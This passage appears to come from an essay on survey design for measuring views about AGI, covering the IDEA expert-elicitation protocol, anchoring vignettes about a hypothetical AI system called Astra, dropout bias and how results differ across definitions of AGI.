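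*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger test that supports the method. The researchers randomly divided 76 people into eight groups to predict 14 measurements on the reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and the second round improved both.

Experts on AI could use this approach to estimate how many of 100 specified two-week software projects Astra would finish without help. During the discussion, they might discover that only some of them had assumed Astra could ask a person questions. Somebody could later run the projects and check the answer. The panel would complement a poll rather than replace it, because 15 experts can't show how common a view is among researchers, and experts who share their evidence may also come to share its errors.

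### What the design cannot do

With two vignettes for each of the five abilities, the questionnaire would ask for 23 answers, plus any written comments. Many people would give up before the end, as some did in the much simpler Copenhagen survey. Højer and colleagues recommend that future surveys ask fewer questions in more detail. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also notes that vignettes make surveys longer and more tiring. The pollster could give each respondent vignettes for only one randomly chosen ability, reducing the total to 15 answers. Similarly, experts who choose to do V-Dem's optional vignettes typically get them for only a fifth of the questions.

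Dropout can also bias the comparison between definitions. If one definition is long and technical, the people who finish that version may be more patient or more interested in AI than those who finish the other, even though the groups were alike at the start. So the pollster should report how many people left each version after reaching the definition.

Even if everybody finished the survey, the results wouldn't show which definition of AGI to use. Suppose 80% of respondents thought Astra met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, 45% thought it met Legg's and 12% thought it met the one in OpenAI's charter. If a journalist wanted to know which figure was the real one, the pollster could ask respondents which definition they prefer, and perhaps 60% would choose Legg's. That would give a dictionary editor good evidence of how people use the term, but an employer deciding which jobs to automate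 might still have good reason to use the charter's definition.
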